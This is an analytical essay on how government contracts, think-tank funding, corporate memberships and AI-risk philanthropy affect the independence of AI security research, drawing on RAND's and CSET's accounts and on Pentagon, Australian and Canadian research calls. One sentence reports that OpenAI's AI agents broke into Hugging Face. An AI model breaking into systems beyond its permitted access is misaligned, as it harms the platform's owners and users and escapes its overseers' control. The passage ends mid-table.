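# Government Demand, Think-Tank Funding and the Independence of Security Research on AI

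## Who studies AI as a security question, and what independence means

In security research on AI, international relations scholars, strategists and defence analysts study how artificial intelligence affects war, deterrence, rivalry between states and national security. They ask, for instance, whether autonomous weapons make a crisis between nuclear powers harder to control, or whether export limits on advanced computer chips slow a rival down. Officials, legislators and journalists use their findings. Many of these researchers depend for their living on defence ministries, technology companies or AI-risk philanthropy, meaning donors who give mainly to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

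Government demand consists of the funding officials provide, the questions they ask, the studies they commission, and the access they give or deny researchers. Researchers compete on policy relevance, meaning how useful their work is to people making decisions now. Policy relevance counts towards both funding and reputation in security studies.

### The producers

University scholars live mainly on their salaries and use research grants to pay for data, travel and assistants. They write first for other scholars, who referee their articles and decide their promotions. A tenured professor can publish a finding that annoys a ministry and keep the job. The drawback is that professors work at a distance from government, and most never see a classified document.

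Think tanks are organisations, usually non-profit, that produce policy analysis for officials, the press and the public. Most have no students and no large endowment, so they must keep raising money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington takes money from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a specialist group, takes nothing from for-profit organisations and relies on philanthropies and individual donors, according to its *Governance* statement.

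Federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run for a US government sponsor, are closer to the state. RAND, a non-profit that began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces, runs four of them, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the Pentagon. The federal rule on these centres, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gives them more access to government data, staff and installations than an ordinary contractor has. In return, they must operate "with objectivity and independence", stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor, which funds and monitors them. The independence requirement seems to protect the government from a contractor's side interests more than it protects analysts from the government.

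RAND also works for other clients and foundations. It describes its research topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and uses philanthropic money for problems too new or urgent to attract a client. Some of its work is classified and goes only to officials, but most is free on RAND's website.

Some newer centres have studied AI from the start. The best known is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Open Philanthropy launched in January 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and colleagues came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. CSET writes for decision-makers, and under its *Funding Policy*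 its agenda combines questions from policymakers and other leaders with topics its own staff choose. Its donors are mostly foundations, individuals and companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos. A centre that takes very little government money can therefore still base part of its agenda on government demand.

### Contracts, grants, gifts, fellowships and memberships

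How much say a funder gets depends a good deal on the legal form of the payment. Core funding supports an institution as a whole, while project funding pays for an agreed piece of work. The usual arrangements range from project funding with strict conditions to core funding with very few.

The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires a federal agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. The buyer can define the question and watch the work closely. It can sometimes also obtain advance or exclusive knowledge of the results, according to Columbia University's *Distinguishing Gifts from Sponsored Projects* (2008).

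With a grant, the agency gives money to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved. If it does, the law calls the arrangement a cooperative agreement. The researcher usually proposes the project but is then bound by the proposal. Columbia lists the typical conditions: milestones, a work plan, sometimes a named person in charge, and the funder's right to take money back or stop paying. A foundation's grant can carry the same terms.

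A gift leaves the donor with the least formal control. Under Harvard University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* (2011), the donor expects nothing of value in return and cannot recover unspent money, but may restrict the gift to a subject or purpose. Think tanks receive similar money. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describes a gift of $2.5 million that Open Philanthropy made in May 2025 for RAND's president to spend at his discretion. The president, Matheny, who had been CSET's first director, divided the money among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund on emerging technology. Formally, the donor had no say in how he divided it. But Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND the year before, and a recipient who hopes for another gift has a reason to keep the donor content, even if the gift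 agreement doesn't require it.

A fellowship pays for a person instead of a study, and the funder's influence comes mostly from choosing that person. Armed forces also use fellowships to place their own officers among researchers for a year or so. The host gains daily contact with people who know how the military works, but can lose it quickly. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ended 93 such placements at 22 institutions. The list attached to the Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) includes four at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and two each at CNAS, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, reported in *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) that the Pentagon's criteria included "public expressions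 in opposition of the Department". The Pentagon's own *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell* (2026) mentions only university programmes that diminish critical thinking, have significant "adversary involvement" or lack rigour. The Pentagon released no analysis, so outsiders cannot tell which ground counted against which host. A think tank reading the criteria would still have learned that public criticism might count against it.

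Corporate membership gives companies access to a think tank's experts. At CNAS, a company paying $35,000 a year can request two private briefings. For $65,000 it can request four and attend selected private roundtables held by the research programmes, and from $125,000 it can request six and nominate an executive for the board of advisors. The Council on Foreign Relations has more than 120 corporate members and charges them between $50,000 and $100,000, according to its *Membership* terms. CNAS accepts every contribution on the written condition that it keeps full control over content, but it also tells prospective corporate partners that they "shape strategic policy conversations". Both can be true, because a member company has no right to decide what a report says, but its executives spend hours talking with the people who write it.

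### Four ways that funding can affect research

A hypothetical centre is deciding whether to study limits on AI chip exports to a rival state. A defence ministry gives it contracts, a chipmaker is a corporate member, and an AI-risk philanthropy pays for most of its core staff.

The agenda effect is the influence of funding on which questions researchers study. Suppose a ministry offers a research centre a contract to study how smugglers get round limits on chip exports to a rival country, but nobody funds a study of whether those limits make the rival more likely to attack the country where the chips are made. The centre will write about smuggling, and the funding will have shaped its research even if everything in the report is correct.

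The conclusion effect occurs when funding influences the answer to a question already chosen. Suppose the centre does ask how long the limits will delay the rival's military AI, and the evidence supports anything from six months to three years. The analyst writes "up to three years" in the summary because the ministry designed the limits. To prove that funding influenced the summary, an outsider would have to know what the same analyst would have written for another client.

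Perspective filtering occurs when funders' choices about whom to support determine which people and views remain in a field, without changing anyone's mind. For example, two young analysts might apply to a research centre, one who thinks chip limits reduce the danger from advanced AI and one who thinks them useless. The philanthropy funding the centre sincerely finds the first analyst's work more promising and pays for a post, while the second goes to work for a bank. Ten years later, a journalist who calls experts in the field finds that nearly all of them favour limits.

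Self-censorship happens when an analyst avoids a topic or softens a finding because of how a funder might react. The centre's smuggling report had a paragraph on the chipmaker's careless resellers, but its author cut it before anyone else saw the draft. The company never asked for the cut and might not have minded the paragraph.

The four overlap. Self-censorship can produce an agenda effect, when an analyst never proposes a topic, or a conclusion effect, when an analyst softens a finding. They differ in how much dishonesty they require, and perspective filtering requires none.

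The distinctions owe much to research on nuclear weapons policy by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris. For *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), they interviewed analysts and grant managers and surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks. In a summary of that work, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they describe outright censorship as rare and self-censorship as common. They give most weight to the funders' power over which questions get attention and which groups of analysts prosper. They are concerned with stakeholder funding, which is money from a body with a financial or political stake in the subject. In the invented centre, the ministry and the chipmaker are clearly stakeholders. The philanthropy is a more debatable case, because it holds a view about chip limits but stands to gain no money or power from them.

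Philanthropies that fund security research can hold policy views of their own. When Open Philanthropy founded CSET, it wrote that national security policymakers were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races worse. It did not dictate findings, but it chose a director it considered unusually attentive to these risks and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

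### Two senses of independence

Independence in research can mean freedom from interest, where the researcher has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Without this freedom, the researcher has a conflict of interest, which means that a secondary interest, such as future funding, could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. Independence can also mean separateness of sources, where two experts' errors do not come from a common cause, so agreement between them is further evidence.

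Researchers can be free of conflicts of interest without having independent evidence, and they can have independent evidence despite conflicts of interest. Two professors with tenure and no outside money might both conclude that smuggling has made the chip limits worthless. Neither has anything to gain, but if both rely on the same leaked estimate of the number of smuggled chips, an error in it would make them both wrong, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. An analyst paid by the chipmaker and another paid by the ministry both have a conflict of interest, because the limits reduce the company's sales and were the ministry's idea. But if they work from different data and both find that the limits have delayed the rival by about a year, their agreement is worth a lot, because their opposing interests cannot explain it.

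Philosophers disagree about how much the second sense should matter. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) argued that a novice faced with disagreeing experts should not simply count how many are on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's argument rests on a principle about non-independent opinions that does not hold in general. The reply has some merit, because if one of the professors had examined how the leaked estimate came about before adopting it, that professor's agreement would add a little support. When experts share a source, their agreement should count for less, by an amount that probability theory can help to set, but it should seldom be ignored.

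The usual safeguards deal almost entirely with conflicts of interest. CSET keeps an internal register of its employees' outside interests and can take someone off a project. IAPS refuses corporate money. Neither measure makes two centres' findings more independent of each other if the same philanthropy funds both, as Open Philanthropy has funded CSET and RAND. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives a sharper example. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company brought in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, the non-profit Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic go public. If outside scrutiny comes to rely on that wealth,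 the budgets of all the groups doing it will rise and fall together with the value of the firms they scrutinise.

### Relying on experts one cannot check

Independence matters more because readers often can't test the research for themselves. The evidence that a rival army has put AI into its targeting may be in intelligence reports, and it takes an engineer to assess a claim about what a given chip can do. In such cases, as Levy (2024) puts it in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, non-experts are forced to rely on experts, people with far greater capacities, far more evidence, or both. Lay readers can judge the research only indirectly, by an expert's past record, whether other experts agree, and who paid for the work. The record is thin here because great powers have not yet fought each other with modern AI, so readers have to rely more on agreement and funding than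 they would in weather forecasting.

Defenders of close ties with government start from the same problem of hidden evidence. If much of what matters is secret, or lies in the working habits of ministries and armed forces, people who talk to officials every week will know things that outsiders do not. They will also waste less time on proposals that no government could carry out. This reasoning underlies both the access that US law gives to federally funded centres and CSET's recruitment from the intelligence agencies. Even Egeland and Pelopidas accept that close relations with governments or companies may help the analysis, depending on the question. Officials also lose when these ties break. Carrie Lee, who used to teach senior officers, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that by ending the fellowships the Pentagon was cutting itself off from "a major engine of research" while putting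 more emphasis on AI. Ma (2026) noted in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools* that Carnegie Mellon, one of the universities on the list, houses the Army's own AI centre.

Critics answer that officials can take access away, and that analysts who depend on it know this. In July 2025, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025), the Pentagon froze out think tanks days after abruptly withdrawing from the Aspen Security Forum, one of the field's most exclusive gatherings. Analysts without Pentagon contacts lost nothing. The scholars Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, whom Egeland and Pelopidas quote, argue that in the nuclear field, institutions that support the existing order get money, political support and policy relevance, while those that deviate from it do not. Egeland and Pelopidas say they value the work of many of the think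 tanks they studied. Their complaint is about which analysts and questions survive in the field as a whole, so showing that a particular report is honest and well made does not answer it.

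## What funding records show

Research institutions publish accounts and donor lists, and some funders publish databases of their grants. These records give names and sums that anyone can check, though each institution decides how much detail to include.

### RAND's accounts

RAND took in $469.7 million in its 2025 fiscal year, net of subcontracts and research it initiated itself, according to *How We're Funded*. The Pentagon and other national security agencies supplied $184.9 million of this, or 39%: $82.1 million from the defence secretary's office and other national security agencies, $55.7 million from the Air Force and $47.1 million from the Army. The Department of Homeland Security supplied another $58.3 million, bringing the security agencies' total to $243.2 million, or 52%.

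Much of the rest has little to do with security. The Department of Health and Human Services alone paid $72.6 million. Contributions and foundation grants brought in $91.4 million (19%), and private companies $2.9 million (under 1%). RAND lists the private clients whose projects totaled at least $100,000, and the list includes none of the big arms manufacturers.

Donors pay for a good part of what RAND publishes on AI, so these totals don't show that the US government pays for most of it. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center credits gifts and operating income in its reports on AI, and names Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn as donors. Good Ventures is a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, Longview advises wealthy donors, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long given money to reduce the risks of AI. Operating income is harder to trace.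 It is what RAND has left over from its other work, so some of it probably came from the government.

Government clients commission some AI research. RAND's client list for 2025 includes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon research agency DARPA and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But RAND doesn't publish how much each client paid or break down its revenue by subject, so outsiders can't work out how much of its AI research government money pays for.

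### Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and CSET

Open Philanthropy publishes more about its gifts to RAND than RAND does. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a first gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 and the largest, $10.5 million, that October. Good Ventures lists two of the 2024 gifts in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The table lists the gifts to RAND after the earlier grants to CSET.

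| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose or later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55m | Founding grant, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8m | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92m | General support, over three years |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5m | Training in technology policy; research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5m | Training; research fund; graduate school; China centre |
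| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5m | Training; research fund |
| 2024, probably July | RAND | $5m | Emerging technology, at the president's discretion |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6m | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5m | Training; research fund; graduate school; China centre |

The six gifts to RAND total $32 million, about 7% of one year of RAND's revenue. Open Philanthropy is a minor funder of RAND as a whole but probably a major funder of its AI policy work. RAND would have to publish a budget for that work before anyone could calculate Open Philanthropy's share.

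The three grants to CSET come to $101.9 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, investigated the founding grant and later recommended at least three of the gifts to RAND. Jason Matheny led each institution when it received the money, except in August 2021, when CSET received $38.92 million five months after he had left for the White House. Open Philanthropy had earlier warned that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left, but it kept funding the centre and later funded RAND under his leadership.

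The founding documents also record Open Philanthropy's fear that CSET might draw so much attention to AI and security that governments would regulate too early and do harm. This worry seems odd in a funder of AI-risk work. Open Philanthropy believed that CSET shared its caution, and it knew some of the staff well. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. This shows that the funder looked closely at the outlook of the people it was paying for, but it doesn't show what CSET's analysts later concluded.

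CSET groups its donors into bands by the amount they gave. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more. Six donors gave between $1 million and $10 million: Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and an individual, Craig Falls. Apple, Microsoft, Google Research, Scale AI and Leidos each gave between $15,000 and $199,999, as did the National Science Foundation, the only government body on the list. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave less than $15,000.

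The bands still allow a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's gifts, assuming the list covers all gifts since 2019 (CSET doesn't date it). The 29 other listed donors gave $7.9 million in total if each gave the least its band allows, and $66.1 million if each gave the most. Open Philanthropy's known grants total $101.9 million, so its share would be between 61% and 93%. The share is probably well above 61%, because that figure requires all six donors in the second band to have given almost $10 million each. Any Open Philanthropy grant after 2021 would raise the share further.

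Philanthropic and corporate money are also harder to separate than they appear on the list. Google.org is Google's charitable arm, and the Musk Foundation belongs to Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models. Counting only the companies listed under their own trading names would leave out most of the money CSET receives from people and firms with a stake in AI.

### Defence contractors and foreign governments

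Washington's general foreign policy think tanks draw on different sources. The broadest count is the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a database that Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute launched in 2025. They used published donor lists to record funding from the US government, foreign governments and Pentagon contractors.

Cleveland-Stout told a Quincy Institute panel discussion, *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), that the leading foreign policy think tanks had received $1.5 billion from the US government (mostly the Pentagon), $110 million from foreign governments and $35 million from defence companies over five years. Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025) reports that the totals cover 50 think tanks from 2019 to 2023, and that 18 of the 50 disclosed nothing about their funding.

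On these figures, the US government supplied 91% of the tracked money and arms manufacturers about 2%, though arms manufacturers get most of the press attention. RAND may account for much of the government share. Its federal revenue in 2025 was about $334 million, and five years at that level would exceed the tracker's whole government total. For a typical think tank that does no contract research for the Pentagon, arms manufacturers and foreign governments matter far more than the totals imply.

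The Quincy Institute extended the tracker to 75 think tanks in March 2026. These think tanks received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from contractors in 2024, according to its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*. Canada gave the most, $4.4 million, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Japan with $3.1 million each and Britain with $2.8 million. Most of the foreign money comes from formal U.S. allies, as Freeman told the Human Rights Foundation.

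The yearly amounts look fairly steady. Between 2019 and 2023, contractors gave an average of $6.9 million a year and foreign governments $22 million. The small rise in 2024 could come entirely from the 25 think tanks that Quincy added. The contractors' money is concentrated in a few think tanks. In 2024, the Atlantic Council received $2.53 million, CNAS $1.42 million and the Aspen Institute $625,000, together about two-thirds of the contractor money that the tracker found. CNAS alone received about a fifth.

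The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is harder to rank. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025, through restricted project funding, unrestricted support or endowment gifts. Five arms manufacturers, among them Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX, each gave at least $250,000, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. Together they gave at least $1.25 million, twice what the Aspen Institute received in 2024. Yet Quincy ranked Aspen third for that year, behind only the Atlantic Council and CNAS. Either the contractors' gifts to CSIS rose sharply after 2024 or Quincy's tracker, whose totals Quincy calls conservative, undercounts them.

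Quincy has its own position in these debates. Cleveland-Stout introduced it at the panel as a think tank working for a world in which "peace is the norm and war is the exception". The philanthropies of George Soros and Charles Koch, who usually back opposite sides in American politics, have both funded it. Quincy publishes *Responsible Statecraft*. When it released the 2026 figures, it suggested that they might explain why so many think tanks supported the American attack on Iran that February. The data do not establish this, because three of the think tanks Quincy criticised over Iran, the American Enterprise Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, disclose no donors. The tracker therefore has no data on whether arms manufacturers fund them.

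The sums come from public lists that readers can check, but Quincy used its own judgement in deciding what to count. It treats MITRE, which gave think tanks $710,000 in 2024, as a Pentagon contractor, while RAND lists MITRE among its non-profit clients. Without MITRE, the contractors' total for 2024 would be a tenth smaller.

The tracker also leaves out private philanthropy, which is a bigger problem for research on AI. Its three categories would show CSET receiving one small government grant and small gifts from Leidos and perhaps a few other Pentagon contractors, but not the $101.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The tracker suits debates about arms sales or the Gulf states, where the interested parties are mostly governments and manufacturers. For AI, readers have to compile similar information from grant databases, one funder at a time.

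### How many think tanks disclose their funders

In the 2026 update, 30 of the 75 think tanks (40%) disclosed nothing about their donors, compared with 36% of the original 50. Many others disclose only in part, hiding some names, leaving out amounts or publishing irregularly, according to *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) by On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies the sector and surveys it every year. The article reports that 35% of think tanks in North America disclose their funding, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa.

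Those percentages are only partly independent confirmation of Quincy's finding, because a co-author of the Quincy study wrote the article and Quincy is one of the partner organisations for the 2025 survey behind it. The data do differ, since the Quincy study used donor lists and On Think Tanks asked think tanks about themselves. Responsible Statecraft repeated the figures and called secrecy worse in the United States than in any other region, but the original article had put Latin America alongside North America as the least transparent regions.

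In an older case, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London took money from Bahrain. Both sides had promised to keep most of it secret, but a document leaked, according to LSE (2017). The institute replied that it accepted no funding that could impinge on its independence. The Bahraini money may have made up nearly half of its income. If so, someone relying on its published list of donors would have missed by far its largest funder.

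### Relying on one donor

CSET's dependence on a single philanthropy is unusual but not rare. In the 2024 survey by On Think Tanks, which drew 297 responses from 95 countries, most think tanks got 30% or less of their funding from their largest donor, while about 20% got 80% or more from one donor. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks presented these figures at the Quincy Institute panel.

*State of the Sector Report 2024* (González Hernando, 2024), a survey of think tanks, found that small think tanks depend most on a single donor, and that the more core funding a think tank has, the more it depends on its largest donor. Researchers want core funding because it lets them choose their own subjects. Terán Valdez argued that the form of funding affects a think tank's autonomy more than its source does, and that a think tank with many short project grants may have little time to develop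 its own ideas even if no single funder dominates. But few donors give core funding on a large scale, so a think tank that avoids the demands of many clients often relies on the goodwill of a single donor. CSET fits this pattern closely, since two of its three known grants from Open Philanthropy were for general support.

In the 2026 State of the Sector survey, 54% of think tanks relied mainly on project grants (On Think Tanks, *Reflections on the State of the Sector survey session*, 2026), and only 18% had mainly core funding (On Think Tanks, *2026 State of the Sector Report*, 2026). Core funding is more common in high-income countries, where 37% of think tanks had mostly core funding in 2025 (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, *State of the Sector Report 2025*, 2025). Reserves also matter, because a think tank with money in the bank can lose a donor and still finish a report the donor dislikes.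 In 2026, 40% of think tanks worldwide had less than three months' operating costs in reserve, while 55% of those in the main English-speaking countries had more than six months'.

Ulloa and colleagues also asked what think tanks do when money runs short. Of the 116 whose income had fallen in the past year, 72% cut operating costs, 40% cut staff and 24% refocused their work to match funders' priorities. That last group, roughly 28 organisations, was reporting an agenda effect in its own work. Because the group is small and spans all policy subjects and regions, the 24% can't be read as a rate for security research. It probably understates the practice, because some directors will not want to admit to it and others will have changed subjects too gradually to think of it as a response to funders.

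The survey also misses think tanks that closed after losing a grant or under political pressure, as Stewart Nixon of the Malaysian think tank IDEAS pointed out when On Think Tanks presented the 2026 results. This matters particularly for perspective filtering. If funders had stopped supporting one school of thought and its think tanks had closed, the finances of the remaining think tanks would still look healthy.

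A large donor can also attract others. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the programme staff of the Bradley Foundation, a conservative American philanthropy, told the Quincy panel that foundations usually ask applicants who else supports them. His colleagues used the answers "for comfort", because recommending a group felt safer if another foundation had already approved it. A donor may therefore matter more than its share of the budget suggests, since some of the other money might not have come without it. A long list of funders is also weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because they may not have judged the group separately.

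### What institutions promise about donors

One way institutions try to protect their research from funders is to refuse money from for-profit organisations, as IAPS does. This removes one source of pressure but leaves a think tank more dependent on its remaining philanthropic funders. The same policy would change little at RAND, where companies supply under 1% of revenue.

Pelopidas applies a stricter rule to his own research programme on nuclear weapons. He told the Quincy panel that the programme takes no money from manufacturers of nuclear weapons, from the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states, including France's, or from advocates of disarmament. The last exclusion sets his policy apart because it treats advocates, like manufacturers, as a possible source of bias. A centre that applied the rule to AI would have to turn down AI-risk philanthropy as well as money from AI companies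 and the Pentagon, and would have trouble paying its staff.

CSET accepts money from AI-risk philanthropy and from AI companies, and relies on its register of employees' outside interests to catch conflicts. It reviews the register twice a year and whenever a new project begins, and can add a disclosure to a report if it finds an overlap. This procedure can catch an analyst who owns shares in a chipmaker, but it has no obvious way to deal with an interest the whole centre shares, such as the hope that its largest donor will renew a grant. CSET also says it accepts funding from parties who respect its intellectual independence, a condition most donors would say they meet.

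RAND describes its research as "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" regardless of sponsor, and its reports on AI state that donors have no influence over findings. These general assurances cover RAND's conclusions but not whether donors influence which subjects it studies.

The Quincy report recommends that Congress go beyond voluntary policies and pass the Think Tank Transparency Act, which would make think tanks disclose their foreign government donors. The law would have exposed a secret arrangement like the one with Bahrain if the institute involved had been American. It would not require think tanks to disclose gifts from technology companies, arms manufacturers or AI-risk philanthropies.

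### What the records leave out

RAND's donor list starts at $100,000 and gives no amounts, so a foundation that gave $100,000 and one that gave $10 million look the same. CSET groups its donors into bands, but the second band is so wide that one donor in it could have given almost ten times as much as another. CSET also lists anonymous donors in its two lowest bands. These donations are small, at $199,999 or less, but readers can't tell whether the donors have an interest in the subjects CSET studies.

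Donors are harder to identify when they give through intermediaries. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the charity should send it. RAND's list includes Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, which run such accounts for many people, but it gives only the charity's name. In one case, RAND adds that Coefficient Giving recommended a gift made through the National Philanthropic Trust. Without that note, the list would not include Coefficient Giving, RAND's largest known AI-risk donor.

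Even a complete list of names and amounts would seldom show which work a gift paid for. Responsible Statecraft points out that CSIS published a brief in favour of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield, and that the five arms manufacturers that gave CSIS at least $250,000 each are all eligible for Golden Dome contracts. The donor list does not show whether the gifts encouraged the brief, the manufacturers chose to support a think tank whose experts already believed in missile defence, or the money went to an unrelated programme.

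Private correspondence can show more than a donor list, which would have given only the country and the sum in the following case. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates for a study of drone exports. According to emails reported by the news site the Intercept, Michèle Flournoy, then the chief executive of CNAS, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. When the study was finished, he praised it and said it would help push the debate in the right direction. CNAS then published a report arguing that American reluctance to sell drones was driving countries to buy from China, and gave the Emirates as an example. The authors may have believed the argument, and it may be correct, but the emails show that the funder saw the plan before the research began and liked the result.

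## What governments ask researchers to study

Only private emails revealed what the Emirati ambassador hoped to get from CNAS, but defence ministries usually publish what they want in calls for proposals, which list the topics they will fund and the criteria they will apply. Political scientists have also surveyed officials about the research they find useful. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to the agenda effect because they show which questions a government rewards, though they can't show what researchers would have studied otherwise.

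### The Pentagon's last Minerva call

The Minerva Research Initiative was the US Department of Defense's programme for university social science. In the last call before the programme closed, the department asked for short outlines, or white papers, by 29 November 2024. It planned to award 15 grants of up to $1 million a year for three to five years, but capped the total at $30 million, so the grants could average no more than $2 million each over their full term. Only universities could lead a project, though think tanks could join as junior partners.

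The Office of the Secretary of Defense asked for research on six topics: social cohesion and conflict, the measurement of influence, the Arctic, climate and culture in Oceania, the social impact of technological change, and deterrence. AI appears by name only under technological change, where the Pentagon listed ten areas of interest. One was what happens to human expertise when AI turns information into "knowledge" and sometimes into decisions. The Pentagon also asked how places of learning will change once machines produce knowledge, and whether new technologies pose risks that call for new approaches to deterrence. Another question was how building machines into "security structures" might change the nature of war and peace. The Pentagon told applicants to consider the moral implications for different societies.

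These are open, academic questions, and a sceptic of military AI could have written a good proposal on several of them. The Pentagon also said it did not mean its descriptions to be restrictive.

Neither the technology topic nor the deterrence topic mentions arms control, American export controls, procurement or limits on the US military's own use of AI. The deterrence topic covers economic pressure mainly as something adversaries do. The Pentagon wanted research on their economic tools and on defences against foreign purchases of technology and real estate. It did not ask how American limits on chip exports affect China's behaviour, though an applicant could have proposed that subject under another question on the list, about why some actions deter a rival and others provoke it.

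Omissions like these are weak evidence on their own, because any list of six topics leaves out most subjects and procurement belongs to other parts of the Pentagon. The selection criteria are stronger evidence. Scientific merit and relevance to the listed topics counted equally, and both counted for more than the project's likely impact, the team's qualifications or the cost. The Pentagon added that it was particularly interested in proposals that "align with and support the 2022 National Defense Strategy". That strategy centres on integrated deterrence, which means combining military force with economic tools, diplomacy and alliances. Scholars who propose an honest test of whether integrated deterrence works can't promise in advance that their findings will support the strategy, even though their work addresses it.

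Officials expected to invite up to 40 applicants to submit full proposals. Academic reviewers could help judge them, but senior Pentagon officials made the final choice, weighing the reviews against the balance of the portfolio and the available money. The Pentagon expected no substantial involvement in the research after that. It therefore mostly influenced which projects were chosen, so the call is much better evidence that funders affect what researchers study than that they affect what researchers conclude.

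### Calls in Australia and Canada

In September 2026 Australia opened a larger competition, worth A$59 million over five years (Australian Department of Defence, *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program grants now open*, 2026). The money is core funding, for salaries, rent and other running costs, but its conditions leave an institute much less freedom than core funding usually does. The official terms, *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program*, require most of an institute's regular work to serve research priorities that the government publishes each year. A defence programme inside a broader institute qualifies only if it grows to make up most of the institute's work. Grantees must give the government an observer's seat on a board, the defence ministry approves their annual plans, and the defence minister decides who gets the money.

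In its *2026-27 priorities for government funding of strategic policy research*, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet calls an "unencumbered sector" essential and repeatedly praises "contestability", meaning open challenge to policy. But it also wants the work it commissions to be "solutions-focused" and "policy-relevant", and it asks for "research that supports the Australian Government in maintaining" its alliances in the region. An institute could more comfortably question how to run an alliance than whether to have one. The document does not name AI, and "critical and emerging technology" appears only once, in a list of economic concerns between cyber security and the move to net zero.

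Australia's Department of Defence also runs a yearly grant scheme for single projects, which must support the ministry's "mission, purpose and priorities". It limits projects to three years so that their recommendations still fit current priorities. In 2026 it received 199 applications and made 15 awards, including to RAND's Australian arm and CSIS. Researchers behind the 184 unsuccessful applications also had to fit their ideas to the ministry's purposes, so a list of grants understates how many researchers a call reaches.

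Canada offers a more direct example on AI. Its Department of National Defence offers *Targeted Engagement Grants* of up to $100,000 for projects that address at least one of the ministry's "Defence Policy Challenges". The scheme drew a record number of applications in 2024–25, according to the ministry's annual report, *Mobilizing Insights in Defence and Security (MINDS)*. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database shows that in February 2026 the ministry began funding three workshops on "advancing the development, adoption, and integration of emerging technologies" in Canadian defence, including AI and autonomous systems. This wording presupposes that the armed forces should adopt more of these technologies, although participants may disagree about what to buy and how quickly.

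CSET works under no such conditions, since it is funded by gifts. But when its staff add their own topics to the questions policymakers bring, they look for areas where more analysis "would be helpful to decision-makers", in CSET's words. Whether a question comes from policymakers or staff, it therefore has to be useful to decision-makers. A question about restraint could qualify if the staff thought some decision-maker needed the answer.

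### What officials say they want from scholars

For their *2011 Policymaker Survey* (2013), the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch tried to identify every senior American national security official who had served under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush. They found contact details for 915 officials, and about a quarter of them, 234, responded. The average respondent was 59 and had spent 24 years in government. They published a journal article on the results in 2014.

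The Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary, which had helped with that survey, repeated many of its questions in the winter of 2017–18. TRIP (2018) received 625 responses, this time including some from trade and development officials. The table gives the percentage of respondents in each survey who called a method "very useful" to policymakers.

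| Method | Avey and Desch, 2011 | TRIP, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
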